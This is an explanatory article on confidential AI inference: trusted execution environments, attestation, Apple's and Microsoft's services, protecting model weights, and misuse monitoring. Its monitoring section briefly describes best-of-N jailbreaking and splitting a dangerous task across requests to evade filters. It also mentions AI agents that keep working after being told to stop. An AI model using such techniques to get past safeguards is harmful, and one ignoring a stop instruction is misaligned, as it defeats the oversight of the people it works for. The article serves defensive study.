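# Confidential AI inference: protecting prompts and model weights with trusted hardware

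## What trusted hardware hides, and from whom

Confidential inference runs a trained AI model so that the people who operate the computers cannot read what passes through them. The model runs in a part of the machine that special hardware isolates from the rest. Depending on the design, this can hide the user's prompts and the model's answers, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or both. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) lists Apple, WhatsApp and Google among the companies with such systems in production. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was testing one, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

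Confidential computing protects data while it is being processed, which ordinary encryption does not. Suppose a hospital wants a model in someone else's data center to summarize a patient's notes. The hospital can encrypt the notes on their way there (data in transit) and require that any stored copy stay encrypted on disk (data at rest). But Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that while the model processes the notes (data in use), they sit in memory as plain text, open to the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and anyone with administrator's rights. *Confidential computing* (2025), from the Swiss cybersecurity center NCSC, still called secure processing a core challenge, especially where a cloud provider controls both the code and the machine.

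The prompt and weights normally have to be decrypted during inference, because it consists largely of matrix multiplications that combine the two, and the processor needs the real values of both. Homomorphic encryption would in principle avoid this by letting a server compute on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the user can open. In the design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged the technique too immature for inference at the scale and speed that AI services need. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) presents Themis, a faster system that runs a model of eight billion parameters on a single NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Themis takes roughly six minutes to process an input of 128 tokens, about a paragraph of text. That is 4.51 times faster than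 the earlier system THOR, which took 1,651.9 seconds, but the same chip does the unencrypted computation in well under a second, and the largest models have hundreds of times as many parameters.

### Three parties and their secrets

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties in inference. The model owner holds the weights, usually because it trained the model but sometimes because it adapted someone else's. The data owner, the hospital in the example above, sends the prompt. The service provider runs the machines. It may rent out bare virtual machines on which the model owner builds a service, or sell inference directly, as Amazon does with Bedrock.

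The model owner wants to hide the weights and architecture from the data owner and the service provider, because anyone who copies them has the model. The data owner wants to hide prompts and answers from the service provider and the model owner. The service provider wants to host the computation and be able to show its customers that it cannot see what it is processing.

Protecting prompts and protecting weights are separate jobs, and a system may do only one. If the hospital uses a model whose weights anyone can download, only the notes need hiding. If a developer installs a secret model on the hospital's own servers, the hospital is both data owner and service provider, and the weights need hiding instead.

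### The definition, and who supplies the parts

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, gives the usual definition of confidential computing: protecting data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Confidential inference applies this to a trained model.

In the definition, "hardware-based" rules out isolation that relies on software alone, because whoever controls a lower layer of a computer can usually defeat the layers above it. For example, an administrator who can load a module into the operating system's kernel can disable a protection in another module. "Attested" means that the hardware can prove to a remote party what it is running. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), a company that moves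 its software onto protected virtual machines without any means of checking the proof gains isolation but does not meet the definition.

The Confidential Computing Consortium agrees on shared terms and hosts open-source software. It does not make the hardware or rate vendors' products. Its *Current Projects* include Veraison, a set of components for services that check attestations, and SPDM Tools, which implements protocols for connecting devices securely to a protected machine. The Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium Establishes Formation with Founding Members and Open Governance Structure* (2019) lists the founding premier members as Alibaba, Arm, Google Cloud, Huawei, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat.

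At least one of these projects, dstack, is already used in commercial inference. It packages ordinary containerized applications to run in protected virtual machines. According to its documentation, its users include NEAR AI and providers on the model marketplace OpenRouter. Miller says the provider Phala also builds on it.

Chip makers supply the isolation. Intel offers TDX, AMD offers SEV-SNP, Arm offers CCA, and NVIDIA offers a confidential mode on its graphics processors from the Hopper generation onward. Cloud companies rent out machines with these features switched on, and Amazon designed its own system, Nitro. The cloud companies also run the surrounding services, such as key stores and attestation checkers.

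### Inside the trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area for running code. Under the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition, it must provide some assurance that outsiders cannot read or alter the data inside, or alter the code. Homomorphic encryption does not protect the code from alteration, so by itself it gives the user no evidence that the server carried out the right computation.

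In the common design, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it when it returns. The key stays in registers that no software can read, whatever its privileges. The hypervisor still allocates memory and disk space, but an administrator who dumps the memory gets ciphertext. The hardware also disables debugging tools such as breakpoints, which would otherwise let the host stop the program and inspect it. Gloria Z notes that the host can still observe which addresses the program touches and when.

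Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single process, had little memory, and required developers to write software specially for them. Current inference systems mostly use confidential virtual machines, in which the TEE protects an entire virtual machine and ordinary software runs unchanged. This adds the virtual machine's operating system, drivers and libraries to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold.

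The cloud provider normally chooses the firmware. According to a mid-2026 newsletter from the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI objected that this prevents users from fully verifying what they are trusting. Nathaniel McCallum of AMD has proposed a machine-image format that would let the customer choose the firmware instead. McCallum demonstrated it with a bootloader of about 12,000 lines of code, while OVMF, an existing firmware package, has 3.6 million.

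### Attestation and key release

A TEE is of little use to the hospital unless the hospital can tell it from an ordinary server whose operator claims to have one. Attestation provides this check, and key release makes access to a secret depend on the result. The general procedure below combines the accounts by the consortium and by Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

1. **The machine measures its software.** During startup, each piece of software goes through a cryptographic hash function, which turns it into a short fingerprint. The hardware folds each fingerprint into a register that software can extend but cannot overwrite: new value = H(old value ‖ fingerprint), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. A change to any component, or to their order, leads to a different final value.
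2. **The TEE makes a fresh key pair.** The private half never leaves protected memory.
3. **The hardware signs.** The checking party, or verifier, sends a random challenge. The hardware combines the measurements, the new public key and the challenge in one document and signs it. A chain of certificates connects the signing key to a secret that the manufacturer built into that particular chip.
4. **The verifier checks the document against a policy.** It tests the signature and the certificates, confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
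5. **The holder of the secret encrypts it to the public key in the document.** Only the TEE with the matching private key can open it.

The host carries every message between the TEE and the outside world, so steps 2 and 3 must protect against a dishonest one. If the public key traveled separately, such a host could forward a genuine attestation and attach its own key. Without the challenge, it could replay an attestation it had saved before a flaw became known.

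The secret is often a decryption key, which a key management service (KMS) releases only after the attestation check succeeds. Sending a prompt doesn't require a KMS, because the hospital's software can check the attestation itself and encrypt the notes with the TEE's public key.

One party can also check a TEE's evidence while another releases the secrets. In *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, Microsoft Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, diagrams a TEE that sends its evidence to an attestation service, gets back a result, and presents it to a secret manager. Cohere relies on Intel's attestation service for its encrypted product. dstack puts the KMS in a separate TEE and takes the authorization rules from smart contracts on a blockchain, so that an operator cannot bypass them.

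The strength of the arrangement depends on what the policy measures. The Confidential Computing Consortium warns that checking only the virtual machine's image does not cover applications that start on it later. Many machines in a data center may have identical measurements but then run different programs. Remote login is worse, since an administrator can use it to change the running system without changing the measurements. The consortium therefore recommends measuring the application itself and removing interactive logins, though this takes work. ANSSI also wants decryption tied cryptographically to attestation, but finds that mature software for this is lacking and that a complete deployment requires deep expertise.

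### Bringing the accelerator inside

Most of a large model's computation runs on accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and exchange data with the CPU over a connection called PCIe. A TEE that covers only the CPU would protect the hospital's notes only until they were sent to the accelerator for processing.

One solution is an accelerator with confidential computing built in. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Intel's and NVIDIA's features fit together. The GPU starts in a confidential state. Encryption covers the PCIe connection to the CPU's TEE and, in machines with several GPUs, the NVLink connections among them. The remote party receives evidence from the CPU about the virtual machine and from the GPU about itself, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain of evidence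 has been verified. This protects prompts, weights and intermediate results along the entire path.

In a design with two trusted execution environments (TEEs), the CPU's TEE decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a stricter version, in which only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key. The CPU then passes along ciphertext it cannot decrypt, so it needs no TEE.

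Built-in support, however, is hard for outsiders to examine. NVIDIA's system is proprietary and highly complex, so in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to piece together how it works before they could test whether data stayed protected while moving between CPU and GPU.

The other solution attaches an ordinary accelerator to a CPU's TEE. Hardware rules can reserve the device for the TEE, such as by letting only certain processor cores address it. Alternatively, the designers can treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this arrangement is not fully secure. Prompts and weights travel from CPU to accelerator unencrypted, so reserving the device keeps other software out but does not stop someone who can tap the connection. The accelerator's memory and debugging functions are also exposed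 unless the designers protect them separately. If the device cannot attest to its own state, the remote party has to infer that state from what the CPU reports.

### What the attacker may control

Confidential inference assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system and hypervisor, the network, and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The attacker might be an intruder, a corrupt employee, or one of the three parties, because each party treats the other two as adversaries.

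Even so, the consortium aims only to make reading a TEE's contents no longer "economically or logically viable", and it concedes that a nation state may judge that differently. Its 2022 analysis counts simple physical attacks, such as monitoring a memory bus, among the threats to defend against. It excludes invasive work on the chip itself, tampering during manufacture, and attacks on availability, so an operator can always switch the machine off. The 2026 paper claims less about physical access, stating that the protection depends partly on the security of the data center. Researchers have tested that dependence by attacking the hardware.

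The model also assumes that attackers cannot use side channels, which are indirect traces such as timing or power use. If a program takes longer to process a 1 in a secret key than a 0, someone who can time it precisely enough can learn about the key without breaking the memory encryption. Chip makers cannot fix every case, and the consortium makes software developers responsible for part of the work.

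Even with a perfect TEE, the hospital would still need to know what the code does with its data. Attestation proves which program is running, but that program may copy every prompt to another server. Gloria Z gives a milder example, in which a user runs a personal AI agent in one of Amazon's TEEs and verifies that the software is exactly what they supplied. The agent then sends its prompts to an outside model, whose provider can read them, even though the attestation is accurate. When somebody else wrote the code, the user generally needs someone trustworthy to read the source and confirm that it produces the measured program.

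Code written in good faith can also have bugs. Measurements mainly describe the software at launch, so they do not change if an attacker breaks into the program later. Once defenders know about the flaw, they can remove the vulnerable version from the list of approved values, but attestation will not alert them to the first break-in. Intel's Raghu Yeluri raised a further problem with AI agents at a conference covered in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026). An agent can run exactly the approved code and still go wrong because of something it has read.

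## How a prompt reaches the model unread by the operator

An iPhone can run small AI models, but some requests need a larger model on a server. Apple introduced a confidential inference service for these requests in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how ordinary servers can expose requests. A load balancer, which distributes incoming requests, often decrypts them on arrival, and an engineer tracing a fault may accidentally log thousands. Staff can also log in to live servers during an outage, and criminals steal staff credentials to get the same access.

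Apple set five requirements for its system: stateless computation, enforceable guarantees, no privileged runtime access, non-targetability and verifiable transparency. Each applies at a particular point in a request's path.

### Through Apple's servers

Suppose someone asks an iPhone to compare two long medical letters, and the phone needs to use a server. The phone builds a request from the prompt, the choice of model and some settings. It also queries a load balancer, which returns a short list of the servers, or nodes, most likely to be free to take the job.

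Non-targetability means that an attacker who has broken into one node cannot steer a particular person's requests to it without a broad attack on the whole system, which Apple would probably notice. The main defense is to hide the sender's identity from the load balancer. The phone leaves identifying details out of the request's metadata and sends its traffic through an Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP) relay that another company runs. The relay receives the phone's internet address but cannot read the request, while Apple's load balancer can read which model the request needs but does not receive the phone's address. An attacker would have to compromise both to steer traffic by address.

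Apple still has to reject requests from unauthorized devices, so the phone attaches a single-use credential that proves its right to use the service without identifying it. The credential relies on RSA blind signatures. In simplified form, the phone encodes the credential as a number m, picks a random number r, and sends Apple m·rᵉ mod N, where N and e make up Apple's public key. Apple signs this by raising it to its private exponent d. The result is mᵈ·r mod N, because raising rᵉ to the power d gives r. The phone divides by r and keeps mᵈ, a valid signature on a number that Apple has never seen. When the credential comes back with a request, Apple can verify its signature but cannot tell which phone it signed for.

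Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access to a node might extract data from it while it is running. The phone encrypts each request only for a short list of nodes, so one compromised node can decrypt only a small share of all requests, and the attacker cannot choose whose.

Before encrypting anything, the phone checks the nodes' certificates and attestations. To provide verifiable transparency, Apple records the measurements of all node software in a transparency log, and it cannot remove an entry without being noticed. The phone encrypts the request's key only to nodes whose measurements match an entry. Apple also promised to publish the software itself, so that researchers can examine a version and confirm that it is the one in the log. They can run a simulated node on a Mac, and Apple pays for reports of serious flaws.

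Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a software version to publish it, so a phone may trust software that no outsider has yet examined. Most of what Apple publishes is compiled code, with source code for only some security-critical parts. The log is therefore more useful for exposing a malicious version afterward than for stopping one from running.

The request travels to a node as ciphertext. The load balancers and gateways on the way do not have the keys, so a badly configured one cannot reveal the prompt. This protection falls under Apple's requirement of enforceable guarantees, which covers protections that rest on technical limits instead of staff policy. On the node, a separate security processor called the Secure Enclave prevents anyone from copying out the decryption key. The node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it, and nobody can add code while it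 is running.

The node decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer. Stateless computation requires that no trace of the request remain afterward. The inference software deletes the data when it finishes, and the node periodically replaces the memory areas that handle user data in case any remains. The Secure Enclave generates a new random key for the data volume at every restart and does not save the old one, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

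No privileged runtime access means that Apple's engineers have no special access to a running node, even during an emergency. The nodes have no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Engineers get only the metrics and log entries that Apple specified and reviewed beforehand.

On these nodes Apple has measured and signed the software of the whole server, not just that of a virtual machine. Apple also designs the chips, writes the software and approves the nodes, so users must trust it in several roles. To guard against tampering, Apple photographs the components at high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch and inspects it again at the data center, where an outside observer monitors the process. Users cannot repeat those inspections, so *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* includes the hardware manufacturer and outside network operators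 among the parties that users of such services must still trust.

### On Google's hardware

In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending the service to Google Cloud for its most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and agents that use tools. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the Google Cloud nodes combine NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, identify the GPUs as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and say that Titan helps ensure that the machine starts with its software and hardware intact.

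The host machines now belong to another company. Apple counts everything from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application as part of the trusted computing base, and applies its transparency and access rules to all of it. Apple and Google developed an open-source host stack for this purpose, which partly answers ANSSI's complaint about cloud firmware. The usual approach is to treat the host's software as hostile and rely on the TEE to keep it out. Apple decided not to rely on that alone, partly because a host can learn things about a TEE through side channels.

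Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, which makes it harder to add a tampered server unnoticed. For components that could leak user data if an attacker took them over, the attestation must rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the part whose signature the rest of the check depends on. If there were only one, an attacker who extracted its signing key could pass off a compromised machine as genuine, so the second root forces the attacker to defeat both vendors' hardware.

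Within each node, a dedicated process reads incoming network data first, so that a malicious message does not immediately reach the rest of the software. A separate confidential virtual machine, which takes no outside input, holds the attested keys. Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, even though Google runs the data center.

Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview over the summer. It also promised to publish the binaries, give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode, and update its security guide later in 2026.

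### An audio file on Azure

Apple's phones encrypt requests with the keys of particular nodes. Microsoft's Azure confidential inferencing instead uses a key that belongs to the service, and a key management service (KMS) controls which machines receive it. *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* (Russinovich, 2024) describes the architecture. Microsoft released the service in preview in September 2024 with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and revised the technical description in December 2025.

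Suppose a clinic wants a transcript of a recorded consultation. Its software obtains the service's public key, along with evidence that a KMS inside a TEE controls the matching private key. It then uses OHTTP to encrypt the recording to that key and send it through a relay. The clinic's network address is visible to the relay, but neither the relay nor the ordinary Azure servers that pass the recording on can decrypt it.

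The recording arrives at a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. The KMS releases the private key for decrypting the recording only if the machine's attestation satisfies the KMS's policy. The machine then decrypts the recording inside the TEE, Whisper transcribes it, and the machine encrypts the transcript so that only the clinic can read it.

This spares the clinic from checking every machine, and Microsoft can add machines without changing the clinic's key. But if the release policy mistakenly approved software that copied recordings, the machine running it would receive the key and could open any recording that reached it. Under Apple's design, by contrast, a compromised node can open only the requests that phones encrypted specifically for it.

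### Other services

Google also runs its own confidential inference service, Private AI Compute, which is separate from the machines it provides for Apple. The table lists it with two services for businesses.

| Service | Hardware | What outsiders can inspect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Private AI Compute | Google's own AI accelerators, with TEEs | A security review by the outside firm NCC Group | In production |
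| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | TEEs that Intel's attestation service checks | Attestation results from Intel | Offered to businesses |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Undisclosed | Attestation planned, details undisclosed | Alpha, in customer tests since November 2026 |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the customer tests on November 25, 2026. On its product page, OpenAI promises confidential computing with verifiable controls but gives no price, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026). IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026) reports that the company has not disclosed how the system works, who is testing it or when it will launch. OpenAI is still expanding its confidential computing capacity, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026). Outsiders cannot judge how OpenAI's protection compares with Apple's until the company names the hardware and says which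 software it will open to inspection.

### Misuse spread over many requests

Apple's servers cannot link one request to the next, because the credential does not identify the user and the nodes keep nothing. This is good for privacy, but it would also hide misuse that is visible only across many requests. A provider can still have software inside the TEE inspect each prompt and refuse dangerous ones, though this works less well against someone who splits a dangerous task across many requests.

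Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. The whole series is plainly an attack, even though any one version may look harmless. Espionage and data extortion can also consist of many ordinary-looking steps. OpenAI is also concerned that AI agents may continue with a task after the user has told them to stop.

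For this reason, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models on June 9, 2026. The rule covers Claude Fable 5 and its successors, and it mainly affected organizations that had zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to keep prompts or answers after processing a request. Anthropic stores the data for customers who use its service directly, while Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud store their customers' data in their own environments. Anthropic says that none of its staff can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after automated systems flag it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

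Many banks, hospitals and law firms must restrict who sees their records, so even limited access by an outside reviewer can be a problem. Stored conversations can also end up in court. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites the copyright suit between The New York Times and OpenAI, in which OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026 in response to these customers, and it entered public beta in late November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes three options that a customer can switch on separately: storing the conversations in its own cloud account, encrypting them with keys that it manages, and making review fully automated. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of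 traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. It sends any flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate. One customer said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Anthropic did not say in the announcement where the detection software runs or what record of the flags the company keeps.

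OpenAI previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing, in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that under zero data retention the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the content on its own machines, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and may share the underlying content, for instance to appeal a decision. The exception is images that the system flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI retains for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

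CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports an August comparison of the two companies' policies by Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic's September announcement narrowed that difference by letting customers hold the content too. The companies still describe alerts differently. OpenAI has said that it receives a limited signal about each one, whereas Anthropic has emphasized that flags go to the customer.

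This matters most if the customer is the one misusing the model. A bank would want to investigate stolen credentials or a rogue employee, but a company running the attack itself would not, and it would also control the stored evidence. Both providers reduce this risk by restricting their arrangements to eligible customers. OpenAI's signal would also give it grounds to cut off an account without reading the prompts, provided the customer could not tamper with the records the detector relies on.

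Storage under the customer's control also offers different protection from a TEE. If a bank keeps its conversation logs in its own account under its own keys, it decides who can open the stored copy. That does not protect a prompt while the model is processing it, or the logs while monitoring software has them decrypted for analysis. Neither company mentioned TEEs when it announced its monitoring system. OpenAI offers a separate component, Private Inference, for protection during processing. The company said in August that it planned to publish a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing in September.

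The two protections could work together if the monitoring software ran in a TEE. Customers could then check through attestation that it released only a category and a severity. Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues more generally in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safety guardrails. Such a monitor would still have to keep some record of past requests and link related ones, and Apple's design deliberately rules out both. Gogia also observed that no system can detect behavior over time without retaining some information. Gogia considers detection from limited signals entirely feasible and says the hard part is verifying it.

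## How model weights stay encrypted, and how training is added

A developer that rents cloud servers, or installs its model in a customer's building, puts its weights on machines that someone else controls. In June 2025, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic published a paper on how those weights could stay encrypted everywhere outside a TEE. The paper is a design study, and neither organization published a working system with it. Irregular says the paper expands on brief advice in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research institute RAND that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, helped write.

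Some companies already protect weights with trusted hardware. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI, which use the confidential mode of Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. The same protection can let outsiders examine a model without seeing its weights. In June 2026 Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in TEEs, described how the organization Pour Demain had tested the inner workings of a 744-billion-parameter model this way.

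### From the finished model to the running service

The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic has three parts: a procedure for encrypting the finished model, a service that decrypts and runs it, and an environment for building the software inside the TEE.

The paper calls the encryption step model provisioning. The model owner encrypts the weights and architecture with one key, and commonly encrypts that key with a second one that stays in a key management service (KMS). The owner can then keep the encrypted model in ordinary cloud storage, because a thief would get only ciphertext. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a version under development with Tinfoil, in which the weights travel inside an encrypted container image, the usual package for cloud software.

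To start the inference service, a loader program on the host launches the TEE and copies in the encrypted model. The TEE sends its attestation and the encrypted model key to the KMS. If the attestation passes, the KMS returns a usable key, and the TEE uses it to decrypt the model, which is unreadable until then.

The program inside the TEE is not secret, and anyone with a copy can reverse-engineer it. It therefore has to be a generic loader that contains nothing specific to the owner's model. As a result, the same program can serve many models and rarely needs to change.

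None of this protects copies of the weights that bypass the procedure, such as the insecure backup the paper mentions. The unencrypted original is also a risk if the owner keeps it after provisioning.

### Where to keep the key

The simplest place to keep the key is the cloud company's own KMS, which may already be able to check attestations. But the model owner's cloud account then controls the policy for releasing the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who steals the password to the owner's administrator account at Amazon Web Services, finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, and edits the policy to grant themselves permission to decrypt. This attack works without breaking the TEE.

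The owner could instead run a KMS on a machine it controls, perhaps at another cloud company or in its own building. Someone who stole access to the cloud account could then no longer edit the policy. However, the owner would have to build a secure key store, check attestation documents correctly, and protect a connection that may cross the internet. A mistake in any of these could expose the key, and whoever administers the machine would become a target.

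The KMS can also run inside the inference TEE and generate a key that never leaves it. Outside administrators then can't edit the KMS's policy or copy the key. However, some TEEs based on virtual machines have no permanent storage of their own, so a restart would erase the key. One workaround is to keep a TEE running continuously with the key in its encrypted memory, but this makes the system harder to operate.

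RAND's report defines five security levels for model weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber institutions and state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation states. RAND recommends them for models with dangerous capabilities. Both levels require the weights' encryption key to be generated and stored inside a TEE, and only a KMS inside the TEE meets that requirement. The other two arrangements let someone outside the TEE, such as an administrator, release the key, and a state can recruit that person or steal their credentials.

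RAND also asks for code that is specified in advance, audited and signed, and for a TEE that resists physical attacks. The last requirement is hard to meet with current products, since the Confidential Computing Consortium itself says that protection depends partly on the security of the data center.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key, wherever it is kept. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline except when the service has to load the weights, so that an intruder has fewer chances to request the key.

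### Software that every party can check

The program in the TEE handles both the weights and the prompts unencrypted. Attestation shows only which program is running, so all three parties have reason to read its source code. The model owner checks whether the weights could leak, while the data owner and the service provider check whether the prompts could. If only the model owner and the service provider could see the code, the data owner would have to trust their account of it. Making the code open source lets the data owner check it too.

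Reading the source code is not enough, because the compiled program that runs may differ from it. A model owner that compiled the code alone could add a function that records prompts, and a service provider that did so could add one that copies weights. An intruder in the build environment could do either without the builder's knowledge.

A reproducible build solves much of this problem, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. One party publishes its file, and the others build their own and compare. Every step must be reproducible, including packaging the program into a TEE image, because the measurement covers the final package. If a build is not reproducible, experts can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, or the parties can rely on a version that a trusted third party has checked.

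Matching files can still share a flaw, because parties who all use the same compromised compiler will produce the same compromised program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that developers were downloading TEE build tools over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them. They advise vetting the tools and minimizing outside code in the image.

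Few services let outsiders rebuild their software. *OpenPcc* (2026) compared six earlier designs and found that neither Google nor Anthropic had published source code or compiled programs for theirs. Apple has released some source code, but not enough to rebuild its server software.

### The cost of loading and answering

Encryption adds work whenever data crosses between the CPU and the GPU. Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, or 1 terabyte (TB). A prompt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes (KB) of text, 25 million times less. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai measured encrypted transfers to a B200 GPU at about 10 gigabytes (GB) per second:

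- Weights: 1,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 100 seconds.
- Prompt: 0.00004 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 4 microseconds.

Small transfers also have a fixed setup time. At the speed Asad and Grunseid measured for a 64 KB transfer, the prompt would take at most about 35 microseconds, which no user would notice.

Encryption can make loading the weights much slower. In a separate test on the same machine, transfers ran at 51.6 GB per second without encryption and 3.5 GB per second with it. At those speeds, our terabyte of weights would take 19 seconds to load unencrypted and almost five minutes encrypted. A real model of this size would be divided among several GPUs, each with its own encrypted channel, so eight GPUs loading at 10 GB per second each could finish in about 13 seconds.

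In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that transfer speed on Tinfoil's machines also depends on the method used. Programmers usually speed up transfers by locking data in place in the CPU's memory, so that the GPU can fetch it directly. In confidential mode, the speed of this method fell from 55.7 GB per second to between 4 and 11. Transfers without locking, which are normally slower, fell only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB per second.

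A service incurs this overhead only at startup if it keeps one model loaded, but at every switch if it alternates between models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, ran three models of seven or eight billion parameters in turn on a single H100 GPU. Throughput was 45–70% higher with confidential mode off. With a deadline of 40 seconds, about 70% of requests finished in time with confidential mode off and about 50% with it on.

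Some systems lose a third of their speed in confidential mode. The prompt is small and should add almost no delay, but the CPU also has to send the GPU a stream of small commands. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. When they ran a nine-billion-parameter model on the popular inference software vLLM, each round of tokens needed about 185 commands. That added 2.28 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.51, and output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

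A second delay comes at the end of each round, when the CPU reads back the new token. The CPU can normally prepare the next round during this copy, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. This reduced throughput by 34–39% on an unmodified version of SGLang, another inference package.

Software changes remove most of both delays. The CPU can record a long series of commands once and replay it with a single instruction, and a separate worker can wait for the token. With these changes, the loss on a 72-billion-parameter model was typically about 1%. Asad and Grunseid report a loss of 1–3% for a well-configured service, with the higher figure for a model spread over eight GPUs.

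NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that throughput fell by 1% to 7.5% when the company tested a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs, using software it had helped adapt. Verma and Drean ran the large model Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with unadapted vLLM. The time between tokens grew by 118% for a single short request but only 49% for 32 long requests handled at once, because a larger batch spreads the fixed delays over more work.

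The delays also tend to take up a smaller share of the running time in larger models. *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré at Stanford, reports a loss of 22% in queries per second for a model of three billion parameters on an H100, but only 0.3% for one of 32 billion. The total number of parameters is not always a good guide to the loss, though. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a 17.7% loss of throughput for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Qwen model is larger but uses only about three billion parameters for each token, which probably explains why its loss was no smaller.

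OpenPcc is also a working prototype, built to protect prompts on hardware that anyone can buy. It combines an Intel processor with TDX and one H100, and Intel's attestation service verifies both chips. Its developers ran Llama-3 8B on vLLM with 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size. The median delay before the first token rose by 6.73%, and the median speed of the tokens after it fell by 3.78%. The worst case was a single 32-token prompt, where the first token took 28.9% longer. A fresh attestation took about two seconds, but the client could reuse the result for up to five minutes.

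These figures compare OpenPcc with an unprotected server that had the same gateway and message handling. This comparison fairly isolates the overhead of confidentiality, but the percentages are smaller than they would be against the bare model. The prototype's client also accepts machines that Intel's service reports as out of date, so a user could send prompts to hardware that lacks recent security fixes.

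### What training adds

Provisioning starts with a finished model, so the weights have normally already existed in readable form on the training machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two remedies for models that need SL4 or SL5. The owner can harden the training servers and destroy the readable weights as soon as the encrypted copy exists, or train the model inside a TEE so that even its own staff never have direct access to the weights. The paper does not cover how to design such a training system.

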